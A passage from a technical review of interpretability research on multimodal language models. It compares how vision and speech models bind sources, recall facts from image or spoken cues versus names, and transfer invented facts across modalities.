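With the ordinary words "image" and "caption", however, the models don't rely on labels alone. Removing the labels, or swapping them so that the photo was labelled as the caption, lowered selectivity, but it stayed positive. If the models had used only the labels, removing them would have brought selectivity down to 0 and swapping them would have reversed the answers. A linear probe could perfectly separate image tokens from text tokens at the backbone's input, and when the label contradicted the content, the models mostly followed the content.

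The averages hide a large difference between the two sources. Questions about the image remained easy under both changes, but selectivity on questions about the caption fell to about chance, and below chance in InternVL3. Without its marker, the caption is not set apart from the other text in the prompt. The effect also depends on what the caption is called. When Hua and colleagues called it "text", removing or swapping the markers made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but when they called it a "document", the same changes sharply reduced performance. The model seems to treat any text as "text", but to need a label to treat a short sentence as a document.

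Markers also change the tokens that follow them. Hua and colleagues ran the models with markers, saved the activations at the photo and caption tokens, and inserted them into a run without markers. For Qwen and Gemma, selectivity on caption questions rose from near chance to about 0.6. Much of the information about the source had moved from the marker into the content tokens, similar to how a binding ID becomes part of an item's state.

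### How training on images changes binding in text

Qwen3-VL-8B answers 76.0 percent of questions correctly on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built from. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (*Seeing to Generalize*, 2026) investigated this difference by training a small 12-layer transformer from scratch. Each prompt describes coloured shapes ("red circle and green triangle") and assigns an item to each ("the circle is item_a and the triangle is item_b"), and the transformer must identify which item belongs to the red shape.

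The model first learned the task from text with up to eight objects. It reached perfect accuracy on prompts of that length and averaged 37.2 percent on longer ones. The researchers then trained it on pictures of the objects instead of descriptions, and finally on a mixture of 80 percent text and 20 percent images. The training examples never contained more than eight objects, but the model's accuracy on longer text prompts rose to 69.5 percent.

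An image takes up many tokens, so the improvement could have come from practice with longer sequences. As a control, Buzeta and colleagues added meaningless tokens between the colour–shape pairs.

| Training | Accuracy on text prompts with more than eight objects |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with added noise tokens | 57.5% |
| Text and images | 69.5% |
| Text and images, with added noise tokens | 83.6% |

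Longer sequences explain part of the gain, but images added something more. To find out what had changed, the researchers used a distinction from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, who had found that language models combine several ways of retrieving bound items. In *positional* binding, the model notes that red was, say, the third colour and retrieves whatever goes with the third place. In what Buzeta and colleagues call *symbolic* binding, it matches the content itself, for instance by copying "red" into the state at "circle" and later looking for the item whose shape carries that colour. (Assouel and colleagues use "symbolic" almost the other way round, for indices that don't depend on content.)

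Buzeta and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which the two strategies predict different answers, and patched activations from one prompt into the other. In the last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. The model trained on images mainly matched content, and continued to do so when it returned to text. Counting positions fails when a prompt has more positions than the model was trained on, but matching content can work at any length.

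The researchers suggest that images make the change necessary because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help predict the answer. They didn't test this property separately from the other differences between images and text. Position IDs are compatible with this explanation, since a VLM can use an object's location to find its features within one picture even if that location doesn't match the object's position in a later list.

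Training on one modality changed how the model handled the other, so the two must share some of the mechanism for in-context binding, at least in this small model. The training transferred a way of retrieving items, not a particular association learned from a picture.

The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. In each of three Qwen generations, the ratio of reliance on content to reliance on position was higher in the VLM than in its text-only counterpart. It rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. Only the Qwen 3 increase is large, and the released models in each pair may differ in more than their training on images.

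## Recalling a fact learned from text when the cue is an image or speech

Suppose a user shows a VLM a photo of Robin Williams and asks who his spouse was. The model probably learned the answer from text, so it has to recognise the person in the photo and then retrieve the fact about him. Researchers call this a *two-hop* problem, after text questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?", where the model has to identify the inventor first. If the question names Robin Williams, the model only has to retrieve the fact.

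A model can answer a question about a photo wrongly because it doesn't recognise the subject or because it doesn't recall the fact. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, collected 15,395 images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. LLaVA-1.5-7B could name the subject of only 925 of them, and the newer Qwen2-VL of 3,143. A comparison across all the images would mostly measure how many subjects each model recognises, so researchers have to discard the images whose subject a model can't name before testing whether it can recall stored facts from an image.

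Cohen and colleagues then asked each of five models about the subjects it had named, once with the image and once with the name. All five did worse with the image, by 4 to 18 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45 percent of the questions correctly from names and 28 percent from images. The comparison may understate the problem, because an image sometimes hints at the answer. For instance, a French team shirt suggests that the athlete wearing it speaks French.

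### Fourteen models and their text baselines

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 14 models. They took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about the subjects without naming them. Each VLM first had to name the subject of an image. If it succeeded, it answered the question from the image, and its original text-only backbone answered the same question from the name. The researchers continued until each pair had answered 1,000 valid questions. Native models have no separate text-only backbone, so for these the researchers compared two prompts to the same model.

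| Model | Type | Correct from name | Correct from image | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 16 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 11 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 5 |
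| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | −4 |

Eleven of the 14 models scored lower with an image cue than with a text cue. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 30 to 19 percent, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40 percent with either cue. Size doesn't prevent the loss, since the 124-billion-parameter Pixtral lost 12 points. Although Qwen2.5-VL is an adapter model, it has almost no gap, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to its multimodal training on more than 4 trillion tokens.

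The smallest gaps may be noise, since chance alone can easily produce a two-point difference with 1,000 questions. The rows also use different questions, because each VLM recognises different subjects. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scores 41 percent as the backbone of LLaVA-MORE and 36 percent as that of Llama-3.2-Vision. The gap within a row is therefore more meaningful than differences between rows.

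Some of the loss in the adapter models could also come from forgetting, since multimodal training can change the backbone. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues found an 18-point gap between text and image cues within the same VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Passing the recognition test shows only that a model can name the subject when asked. The model can use all its layers to do this, but to answer a question about the subject, it has to identify the subject early enough for later layers to use the identity.

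### Recognition after the early MLPs have run

In a text-only model, early MLPs add facts about the subject at the tokens of its name. Each layer processes a token only once, so if a VLM doesn't recognise the subject of a photo until the middle layers, the MLPs that would have supplied the facts have already run. Venhoff and colleagues propose that this causes the gap.

They looked for the layers that matter with *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching. They added noise to the name in the text version of a question, or to the image tokens in the visual version. L is the resulting change in the model's prediction for the next token, measured as a KL divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ. The score of a sublayer with output h at one token is

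a = | ∇L · (h_clean − h_noisy) |

where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to h in the noisy run. The score estimates how much restoring that one output would change the prediction. It saves the researchers from having to run the model again for every location, but it is a linear estimate and can be inaccurate when the change is large.

Venhoff and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. The text-only backbones had two important sites, one in the early layers at the name and one in the middle to late layers at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same two sites when the cue was an image. The three LLaVA models they tested had only the site at the last token.

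LLaVA had answered these questions correctly, so it can recall some facts without the early site. It may be using one of the deeper alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found in text-only models.

To find out when recognition happens, Venhoff and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed. Each picture came with a factual question, and the input to the probe at each layer was the average state of the question tokens. In the LLaVA models, the probes were inaccurate in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, they were accurate from the early layers onward.

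The probes use the question tokens, so they show when the subject's identity reaches the question, but the image tokens could contain it earlier. The timing could also differ for individual people and buildings, because ImageNet's classes are kinds of animals and objects.

Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts for visual questions in layers 1 to 4, while Venhoff and colleagues found no such early site. A difference in method can explain this. Basu and colleagues kept the photo and changed the words that referred to it, whereas Venhoff and colleagues damaged the photo and kept the words. The early activations at those words contain little information from the photo, so damaging the photo hardly changes them, and restoring them has little effect. This supports the reading that the early layers in Basu and colleagues' study only connected the question to the photo.

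The late site doesn't show where LLaVA stores its facts either, because attention at the last token may only collect what earlier positions have retrieved.

### Adding the missing outputs

If LLaVA fails because the early MLPs never process the subject's identity, supplying the outputs those MLPs produce from text should correct some of its answers. For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that the VLM had answered wrongly and its backbone correctly. They ran the backbone on the text version, saved the outputs of its early MLPs at the subject's name, and inserted them into the VLM while it processed the image version.

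The image version has no name tokens, so they had to choose where to insert the outputs. For each position, they used gradients to estimate how far the patch would move the VLM towards the backbone's answer, then chose the position with the highest estimate. Patching there repaired 35 percent of the answers on average, compared with 16 percent when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. A third method, back-patching, repaired 13 percent.

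With about 300 questions in total, the 19-point margin over random positions is too large to be chance. It isn't a clean test of the theory, though, because part of the margin could come from optimising the patch towards an answer the researchers already had. They chose each position by how much it favoured the backbone's answer, which was correct on all these questions. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one for each model.

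The random patches used outputs from the right name and produced nearly half as many repairs as the optimised patches, even with those outputs placed almost anywhere. The outputs may already contain the answer, since early MLPs add many facts about a subject at once. LLaVA's later layers would then only have to copy it. A stronger control would insert the outputs for a different entity at a position optimised in the same way.

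The results show that LLaVA can use what its backbone's early MLPs produce from a name, and the benefit shrank when the researchers also patched later layers. That makes the missing outputs a plausible cause of the gap. But the patch bypasses those MLPs in LLaVA, so it doesn't test whether they would produce the same facts if the model recognised the photo earlier. The patch also left about two thirds of the answers wrong.

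### Too little depth, weak links or separate circuits

Cohen and colleagues had proposed a slightly different explanation, that recognising an image uses so many layers that too few remain to retrieve the fact. Venhoff and colleagues think the problem is which layers the model has missed, rather than how many are left.

Cohen and colleagues tested how late recognition happens by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify the subject of one image while replacing its image-token states with those from another. When they replaced the states at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the new subject, even if the original was LeBron James and the replacement was the Spotify logo. When they replaced them at around layer 20 of 32, the model switched to naming the original subject, whose identity had presumably moved to later tokens by then. Models also often gave the name of the person in the photo when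 asked for that person's spouse or parent, a mistake that fits late recognition.

But another of their experiments counts against the idea that the number of remaining layers is the main problem. They froze the image tokens at their state in an early layer until layer 20. Even with the image tokens frozen from the start, one version of LLaVA-MORE could still name about a third of its subjects, and the other about half. Recognizing these subjects early should leave more layers for recall, so the gap between image and name should be smaller for them. The gap was slightly larger, at 18 points in both versions, compared with 15 and 17 for subjects that needed more processing.

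Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity was available at the image tokens but didn't reach the question tokens in time. The result also limits the theory of missed MLPs, because the frozen states may not have matched the keys of the early MLPs even though later layers could extract the identity from them. Early recognition would help only if it produced the right kind of vector at a position where the early MLPs could use it.

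In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as a failure to link a visual reference to the model's knowledge. They tested seven VLMs with a stricter filter, keeping a question only if the model recognised the subject, answered correctly given both the image and the name, and failed given only an uninformative image, such as random pixels. On these questions, the models' accuracy averaged 84.7 percent from the name and 42.1 percent from the image.

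This gap is much larger than the others, partly because Ashok and colleagues kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly with the name present, which favours the text version. The size of the gap therefore isn't comparable with the results of Venhoff and colleagues, although the direction is the same.

One of their tests suggests that the problem extends beyond stored facts. The models received an image of a handwritten digit and had to add it to another number or multiply the two, as in "the digit in the image + 17 =". They were right 99 percent of the time when the text gave the digit and 31 percent when only the image did, even though they could identify the digit. This task doesn't require looking up a fact about an entity, so a theory based only on fact retrieval is probably too narrow.

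Linear probes trained on the internal states of a LLaVA model could predict these failures with 93 to 99 percent accuracy on the four datasets, but their accuracy was only 64 percent on a separate set of ordinary visual questions that require outside knowledge. When recall succeeded, the answer also gained probability earlier in the network. These signs can help detect unreliable answers, but they don't identify the cause, because an answer could look uncertain inside the model whether the model identified the subject late, the link was weak or something else went wrong.

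Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the components that three VLMs use for text and image versions of five tasks, including factual recall. A *circuit* here is a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons, at particular positions, that preserves at least 80 percent of the model's preference for the right answer when the researchers replace all other activations with those from a different prompt. The text and image circuits shared an average of 18 percent of their components, after correction for chance.

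The image and text circuits overlapped very little where the model processes the image or its text equivalent. The overlap was 12 percent at the question tokens and 38 percent at the last token. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. Swapping the components at the question tokens or the last token hardly affected performance, so largely different components were doing similar work. Swapping the components that process the image and its text equivalent worked no better than substituting random ones.

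A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored a fact twice. The failed swap fits the idea that the important difference arises while the model processes the subject, before it combines the subject with the question.

The two studies of Gemma-3-12B compared its components at different levels of detail, which may explain why their results can look contradictory. Venhoff and colleagues compared whole sublayers and found that the model uses the same two sites for images and names. Nikankin and colleagues compared individual neurons and heads, and images and names could activate different neurons in the same MLP. The studies also disagree about whether Gemma recalls facts less accurately from images than from names. Nikankin and colleagues measured 81 percent accuracy from names and 67 percent from images, but they used many more image prompts than text prompts and don't describe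 excluding images that Gemma didn't recognise. Those images could account for much of the gap.

### Sending image states back through the network

In *back-patching*, a researcher runs a model once and saves the states of the image tokens from later layers. The researcher then runs the model again and replaces the states in earlier layers with the saved ones, which pass through the layers in between a second time. If the model normally recognises the subject too late for the earlier layers to use that information, back-patching should make it available to them.

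Nikankin and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 points and closed about 32 percent of the gap between image and text. Venhoff and colleagues found that it repaired only 13 percent of LLaVA's wrong answers. Most of this difference disappears when the comparison covers only factual recall, where back-patching did little in either study:

| Model | Correct from name | Correct from image | Gain from back-patching, in points |
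|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 |

These gains close between 6 and 13 percent of the gap. The higher average comes from the other tasks, especially judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, where Pixtral gained 17.8 points. The measures also differ, since Nikankin and colleagues report the net change over all questions, while Venhoff and colleagues tested only wrong answers and so couldn't tell whether back-patching also made correct answers wrong.

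Back-patching runs some layers twice, and the extra computation alone might help. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions, whose states don't need to become more like text. On most tasks, the control produced smaller gains than back-patching the image versions. But on factual recall in Qwen and Gemma, the control did better for more than half of the layer combinations, so there is little evidence that the small factual-recall gains in these two models came from making image states more like text.

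The choice of layers may explain some of the weak results in LLaVA. In the 7-billion-parameter version, Venhoff and colleagues moved states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. Most of these source layers are too early if LLaVA recognises the subject around the middle of the network. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they moved states from layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23. These source layers are late enough, but the states were inserted after the early MLPs. Neither setting quite matches what their theory requires, so the poor results are weak evidence against it.

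Back-patching also changes only the image tokens. If the model completes recognition at the question tokens or the last token, the states that back-patching reinserts may not contain the identity. Nikankin and colleagues similarly suggest that factual recall may need better processing at the question tokens.

### Naming the subject in text first

A model can also get another chance to recall a fact by first writing the subject's name. Once it has written "Robin Williams", the name becomes part of the input, and the early MLPs process it as they would in any text prompt. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking the VLMs to describe the image, identify the subject and summarise what they knew about it before answering. The text-only models were given the name and summarised what they knew about the subject before answering. The table shows the effect on six of the 14 models.

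| Model | Image, direct answer | Image, with reasoning | Name, direct answer | Name, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36% | 48% | 41% | 45% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56% | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 43% | 30% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% | 37% | 44% | 45% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23% | 28% | 41% | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% | 18% | 30% | 35% |

Pixtral-12B gained 12 points and overtook its text baseline. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed half of its gap. In LLaVA-MORE, both versions gained 5 points, so the gap stayed the same. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point while its backbone gained 5. Venhoff and colleagues say that reasoning often made the smaller model's output less structured, so it may have scored lower partly because it had trouble following the answer format.

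The prompt has the model name the subject, but also describe the picture and recall background facts, which could also help. Venhoff and colleagues don't separate these effects or report how often the models wrote the right name. Still, in most of the 14 models, reasoning helped more with images than with names, as expected if writing the name lets the model recall facts it couldn't reach before.

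This is good evidence that the facts were already somewhere in the model, because its weights didn't change. But it can't show whether images and text use one stored entry or two. Writing the name turns a visual question into a text question, and the model could then recall the fact even if it had a separate visual entry for the subject that lacked it.

Newer models often reason in text before they answer, and their larger problem seems to be recognition. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such VLMs on 1,257 questions about the subjects of images, including subjects the models failed to recognise. On average, misrecognition accounted for 76.3 percent of the errors. Given the subject's name instead of the image, the models correctly answered 84.9 percent of the questions they had missed through misrecognition, so they usually had the fact but had misidentified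 the subject.

More description doesn't necessarily help a model recognize the subject of an image. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had led to the wrong subject and inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess. Recognition rose by 13.3 points when the sentence gave a distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, but by only 2.1 when it described the image generally. The researchers used only clues that let another model name the subject from the clue alone, which selected for clues that work through text. Recognition can itself depend on an association that the model reaches by putting part of the image into words.

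They then trained two models to mention such clues when identifying a subject. The models' accuracy on factual questions rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points on average, even though neither model was trained on those questions. The gains are small, but they fit the idea that better recognition gives access to facts the models already have.

Ashok and colleagues point out that naming the subject first also takes more computation, and that a description of a crowded photo may leave out the object the question is about. If the model names the wrong subject, it may then answer the question accurately for that subject instead of the intended one.

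### Spoken questions

Speech is a useful comparison because a spoken question can contain the same words as a written one. The model still has to turn sounds into representations that can retrieve facts learned from text, but it doesn't have to recognise a face or a building.

SpiritLM is a language model built on Llama 2 and trained on a mix of text and speech, with the speech represented as discrete tokens. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) used *causal mediation analysis*, here the same procedure as causal tracing, to find which activations affect the model's recall of facts. They took prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", produced spoken versions with a speech synthesiser and kept those that the model completed correctly.

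With text input, SpiritLM gave almost the same results as its backbone, with strong effects around the subject and at the last token. With speech, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though Modica and colleagues still detected some around the subject. They conclude that the text mechanism carries over to speech only partly.

All the spoken prompts in this analysis led to correct answers, so the weaker effects don't necessarily mean weaker recall. A spoken name takes up more tokens than a written one, so restoring a small part of it may repair less of the damage. Basu and colleagues had a similar problem with the noise in LLaVA's image tokens. Errors in the speech could also contribute, since a speech recogniser got 19 percent of the words in the synthesised prompts wrong, especially names. The experiment covers only one model and doesn't compare its accuracy on spoken and written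 questions.

Other models of this kind seem to turn speech into something like text internally. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, applied the logit lens to a speech model based on Llama 3.2. At speech tokens, the most probable outputs were speech tokens in the first layers, text in most later layers, and speech again in the last few. For 62 percent of spoken words, the matching text was among the ten most probable tokens at some layer, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe speech. After a spoken prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, "London" became readable inside the model.

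This *implicit transcription* was strong only in models that started from a trained language model and then learned from sequences mixing speech and text. When either condition was missing, the share of recovered words was 6 percent or less. Models that transcribed more also tended to recall facts from speech better (rank correlation 0.70). This fits the idea that the model uses a text-like state to retrieve stored facts from speech, but Sternberg and colleagues didn't change the transcription to see whether recall changed too. They also didn't find that the model consistently transcribed the speech before predicting the answer.

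A model may fail to recall a fact from speech even when its internal state resembles the one produced by text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared spoken and written versions of the same questions in four speech models using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of internal similarities. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text became closely aligned in the middle layers. But for questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly in only one modality, its preference for the right answer still differed between speech and text in the late layers.

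High CKA doesn't guarantee that speech and text retrieve the same facts. If the rows of X are the vectors for one input, CKA uses only their dot products, XXᵀ. Rotating all the vectors by a matrix Q gives XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the alignment score doesn't change. But an MLP key responds to a vector's direction, so the rotated vectors may no longer match it. Hsu and colleagues didn't show that a rotation causes the gap, and in Qwen2-Audio even the alignment was weak.

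Their questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, so the results apply only indirectly to factual recall. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap between text and speech was 3 points on a broad knowledge test and 13 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the 13-point gap came from puzzles about who is telling the truth, where accuracy fell from 90 percent with text to 52 percent with speech.

Transcribing a spoken question first is equivalent to naming the subject of a photo. It raised accuracy on the reasoning tasks from 59.9 to 67.4 percent, still below the 72.7 percent for the original text, but lowered accuracy on the knowledge test from 70.2 to 59.2 percent. Transcription also changed how the questions and answer options reached the model, so the lower knowledge score may have little to do with access to stored facts.

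## Training on one input modality and testing on the other

The experiments with photos and speech assume that the models learned their facts from text, but nobody can check this. If a multimodal model names Robin Williams's spouse from a photo of him, it may have learned the answer from an article or from the caption under a picture of the couple. To test whether an association crosses between modalities, researchers have to know which modality the model learned it from. So they invent facts, which can't be in the model's earlier training data, and teach them through one modality only.

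Results with real facts are much harder to interpret. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, fine-tuned VLMs on multiple-choice questions in one modality and tested them in the other. Training on text consistently improved the answers to image questions. Training on images improved the answers to text questions less, by 1.2 percent (Llama-3.2-Vision-11B) to 8.6 percent (LLaVA-1.6-7B). But the models may already have known many of the facts. The test questions also covered different facts from the training questions, which prevents leakage but means that the gains can't come from facts learned during fine-tuning. They more likely come from practice with the question format.

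### Invented people

The full experiment trains a separate copy of a model on each modality and tests each copy on both. The portrait experiment is half of this design. For the other half, Wen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b on 100 written descriptions of each invented person, then tested it on new descriptions and new portraits.

| Training | Names given from a description | Names given from a portrait |
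|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Portraits | 62–68% | 100% |

After training on descriptions, the transfer gap is 64 to 65 points, nearly twice as large as after training on portraits, so names learned from portraits transfer to descriptions better than the reverse. Each range covers three training runs that differed in what else the model learned. With one test item per person, differences of a few points within a range could be chance, but the difference between 36 and 62 percent is too large to be chance.

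The model could also narrow down the names, because Wen and colleagues chose them to fit each person's gender and one of eight demographic identities, such as Korean or Mexican. Blind guessing is therefore too low a baseline. If the people are spread evenly over the 16 combinations, a model that used only gender and identity would choose among about six names and be right about 16 percent of the time. The 35 percent accuracy for portraits is roughly double that.

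These people are also easier to describe than real ones, because a description can list every feature of their appearance. Most real faces can't be described that completely, so the gap could well be larger for real people.

Wen and colleagues don't explain why the transfer is uneven. One untested explanation is that the descriptions of a person repeat the same few phrases, so a model trained on them can learn to respond to the wording, which a portrait doesn't reproduce. A model trained on portraits has no wording to rely on, so it may attach the name to internal states that represent curly hair or a pink shirt, and words can produce those states too.

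Wen and colleagues tested whether better training narrows the gap between the two modalities. In one version, the model trained repeatedly on a single portrait or description of each person. With portraits, its accuracy began to fall after 25 passes because it overfit to that picture. Using a new portrait or description on every pass prevented this and brought accuracy on the trained modality close to 100 percent. But the transfer rate, which they define as the slope of accuracy on the untrained modality plotted against accuracy on the trained one, hardly changed. It was also nearly the same in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, although these larger models were more accurate in both modalities.

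The slope doesn't describe the end of training well. After the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the trained modality, its accuracy on the other one kept rising, especially from image to text. A perfect score on the write route therefore doesn't mean the model has finished learning the binding.

Telling the model in the prompt to recall what it had learned from the other modality made no significant difference. Adding image–caption pairs to the training data helped when the pairs came from the same kind of synthetic portraits and descriptions. Ordinary photos and captions from COCO, a standard dataset, brought no similar benefit.

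The captioning task didn't require the model to produce names. It taught the model how portraits of this kind correspond to descriptions, and the model could then recall more of the names through the other modality. This is what we would expect if the model has a single entry that it can't reach very well by the second route. However, the model trained on the captioning pairs while it was learning the names, so the pairs may have changed how it stored the names rather than improved its access to names it had already stored.

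### From a face to a name to a number

Each invented person also had a random three-digit favourite number. Wen and colleagues taught the model to give the name from one kind of cue and, separately, to give the number from the name. Then they asked for the number directly from a description or a portrait, which requires the model to combine the two associations.

| How the model learned the names | Number from the name | Number from a description | Number from a portrait |
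|---|---|---|---|
| From descriptions | 99% | 11% | 5% |
| From portraits | 99% | 27% | 65% |

The model that learned from descriptions could name every person and give almost every number from the name, but it could rarely give the number from the description. Text-only models have the same difficulty with facts they learn separately. The model's strong performance with portraits is unusual, since most VLMs recall facts less well from images than from text.

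Gemma may be a favourable case, since the larger Gemma 3 models that Venhoff and colleagues tested had no gap between images and names. A description, by contrast, spreads its information over dozens of words, and the model may not identify the person until too late. This is only a guess, because Wen and colleagues didn't examine the model's internals.

Another model learned the names from descriptions and the numbers from portraits. It gave the right number for every new portrait, so it could tell all 100 people apart by sight. But it named only 36 percent of them from portraits, compared with 35 percent for a model that had learned both from descriptions. A failure to distinguish the portraits therefore can't be the main cause of the original gap. The model seems to lack a connection between its representation of a portrait and whatever it has linked to the name.

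The models also struggled to give the number that went with a name when they had learned both from descriptions of appearance. One model gave every name and number correctly from the descriptions, but only 8 percent of the numbers from the names. In its training, names had appeared only as answers, never in questions.

### Images in pieces

The invented people were new to the model, so it had to learn both what they looked like and what to call them. In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead attached new labels to things VLMs already knew. They took 20 pictures each of foods, animals and landmarks and gave every picture an arbitrary ID, such as "ar957". They cut each picture into 4, 16 or 64 pieces and fine-tuned VLMs to give the picture's ID when shown any one piece on its own.

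After training, the researchers asked the models for the ID in two ways. One prompt showed the full image, and the other contained only a text reference, as in "The cat is associated with ID". The training text had called the subject just an animal, a food or a landmark, so the models had never trained on the word "cat" together with the ID.

To measure success, Zhou and colleagues computed the model's probability for each of the 20 IDs and counted how many were more probable than the right one. This count is 0 if the right ID ranks first, and it averages (0 + 1 + … + 19) / 20 = 9.5 if the order is random. The measure detects learning too weak to change the model's answers, because the right ID can move up the ranking without reaching the top.

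With whole pictures, every model did well. The worst average rank, for Gemma-3-12B on foods in 64 pieces, was below 3. With text references, most models did better than chance, but the right ID usually wasn't probable enough for the model to produce it reliably. Guessing would give an average rank of 9.5 in the long run. Each average here covers only 20 pictures, though, so a model that guessed would typically score about a point above or below that, and small improvements on chance mean little.

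Unexpectedly, models trained on quarters of a picture did better with text references than models trained on whole pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cutting up the pictures adds useful variety, much as varied portraits did for the invented people. The models trained on quarters also saw more examples, 400 compared with 300. When the pictures were cut into 64 pieces, all the models except Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL fell to nearly chance on foods and animals. Landmarks were easier, because a small piece of a famous building can be enough to recognise it.

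Zhou and colleagues removed pieces whose subject a model could already identify, to check whether the models had learned only from those few. The results were still clearly better than chance. During training, the models also got better at identifying which subject an unclear piece came from, although they trained only on IDs.

Zhou and colleagues call this ability visual stitching, but the models may not be reassembling the picture. If a model learns to give the same ID for a dog's face and a patch of brown fur, its internal states for them can become more alike, and it may then associate the fur with "dog" as well. Results consistently got worse when the models were told where each piece belonged, which would be odd if they were reassembling pictures.

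The experiment means that filtering an image out of the training data may not stop a model from learning what the image shows. It also shows how a model can get from a word to a label it learned from images alone. The models already connected the word "cat" with the look of a cat, so training only had to link that look to the ID.

### Replacing old facts and adding new ones

*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer on nearly 26,000 facts, divided into two kinds. The *updated* facts come from questions about photos that both InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly. GPT-4o then replaced each answer with an invented one of the same type, such as Germany instead of Canada for an animal's habitat. The *new* facts concern subjects added to Wikipedia between February and November 2025, after both models were released.

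Each fact has an image version and a text version. The image version has a photo and a question about "this flower", and the text version uses the name of the flower instead of the photo. The table gives the share of answers that contained the right words after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

| Facts | Training | Test | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Image | Image | 35.2% | 38.4% |
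| | Image | Text | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| | Text | Image | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| New | Image | Image | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| | Image | Text | 13.7% | 13.6% |
| | Text | Image | 11.7% | 14.7% |

For updated facts, training on text and testing on images worked better than the reverse, and the same was true of the four other fine-tuning methods that Fu and colleagues tried. They did not test the text-trained models on text, so their results don't show how large the transfer gap is for facts learned from text. The results therefore may not contradict what Wen and colleagues found, although they appear to. For example, if InternVL had answered 50 percent of the text questions after training on text, its 27.6 percent on images would mean a gap of about 22 points, larger than the 15 points in the other direction.

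New facts transferred differently. In InternVL, they transferred somewhat better from image to text, and in Qwen, the better direction depended on the training method. These results are hard to interpret because the models may have had no way to link faces to names. The text examples give a new actor's name but not her face, and the image examples show her face with the words "this person" in place of her name, so a model could connect the two only if it already knew who she was. With updated facts, the models had already answered a question about each photo correctly, so they probably recognised many of the subjects. On the new facts, untrained models gave the right answer about 5 percent of the time, probably by luck, and some of the improvement after training may come from learning what kinds of answers to expect.

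After training on updated facts in text, InternVL gave the old answer to only 6.2 percent of the image questions, all of which it had answered that way before. It gave the new answer to 27.6 percent, and about two thirds of its answers were neither. If the two routes had separate entries, the old answer should have survived for images. The results also don't fit a single entry equally accessible through both routes, because the new answer appeared too rarely.

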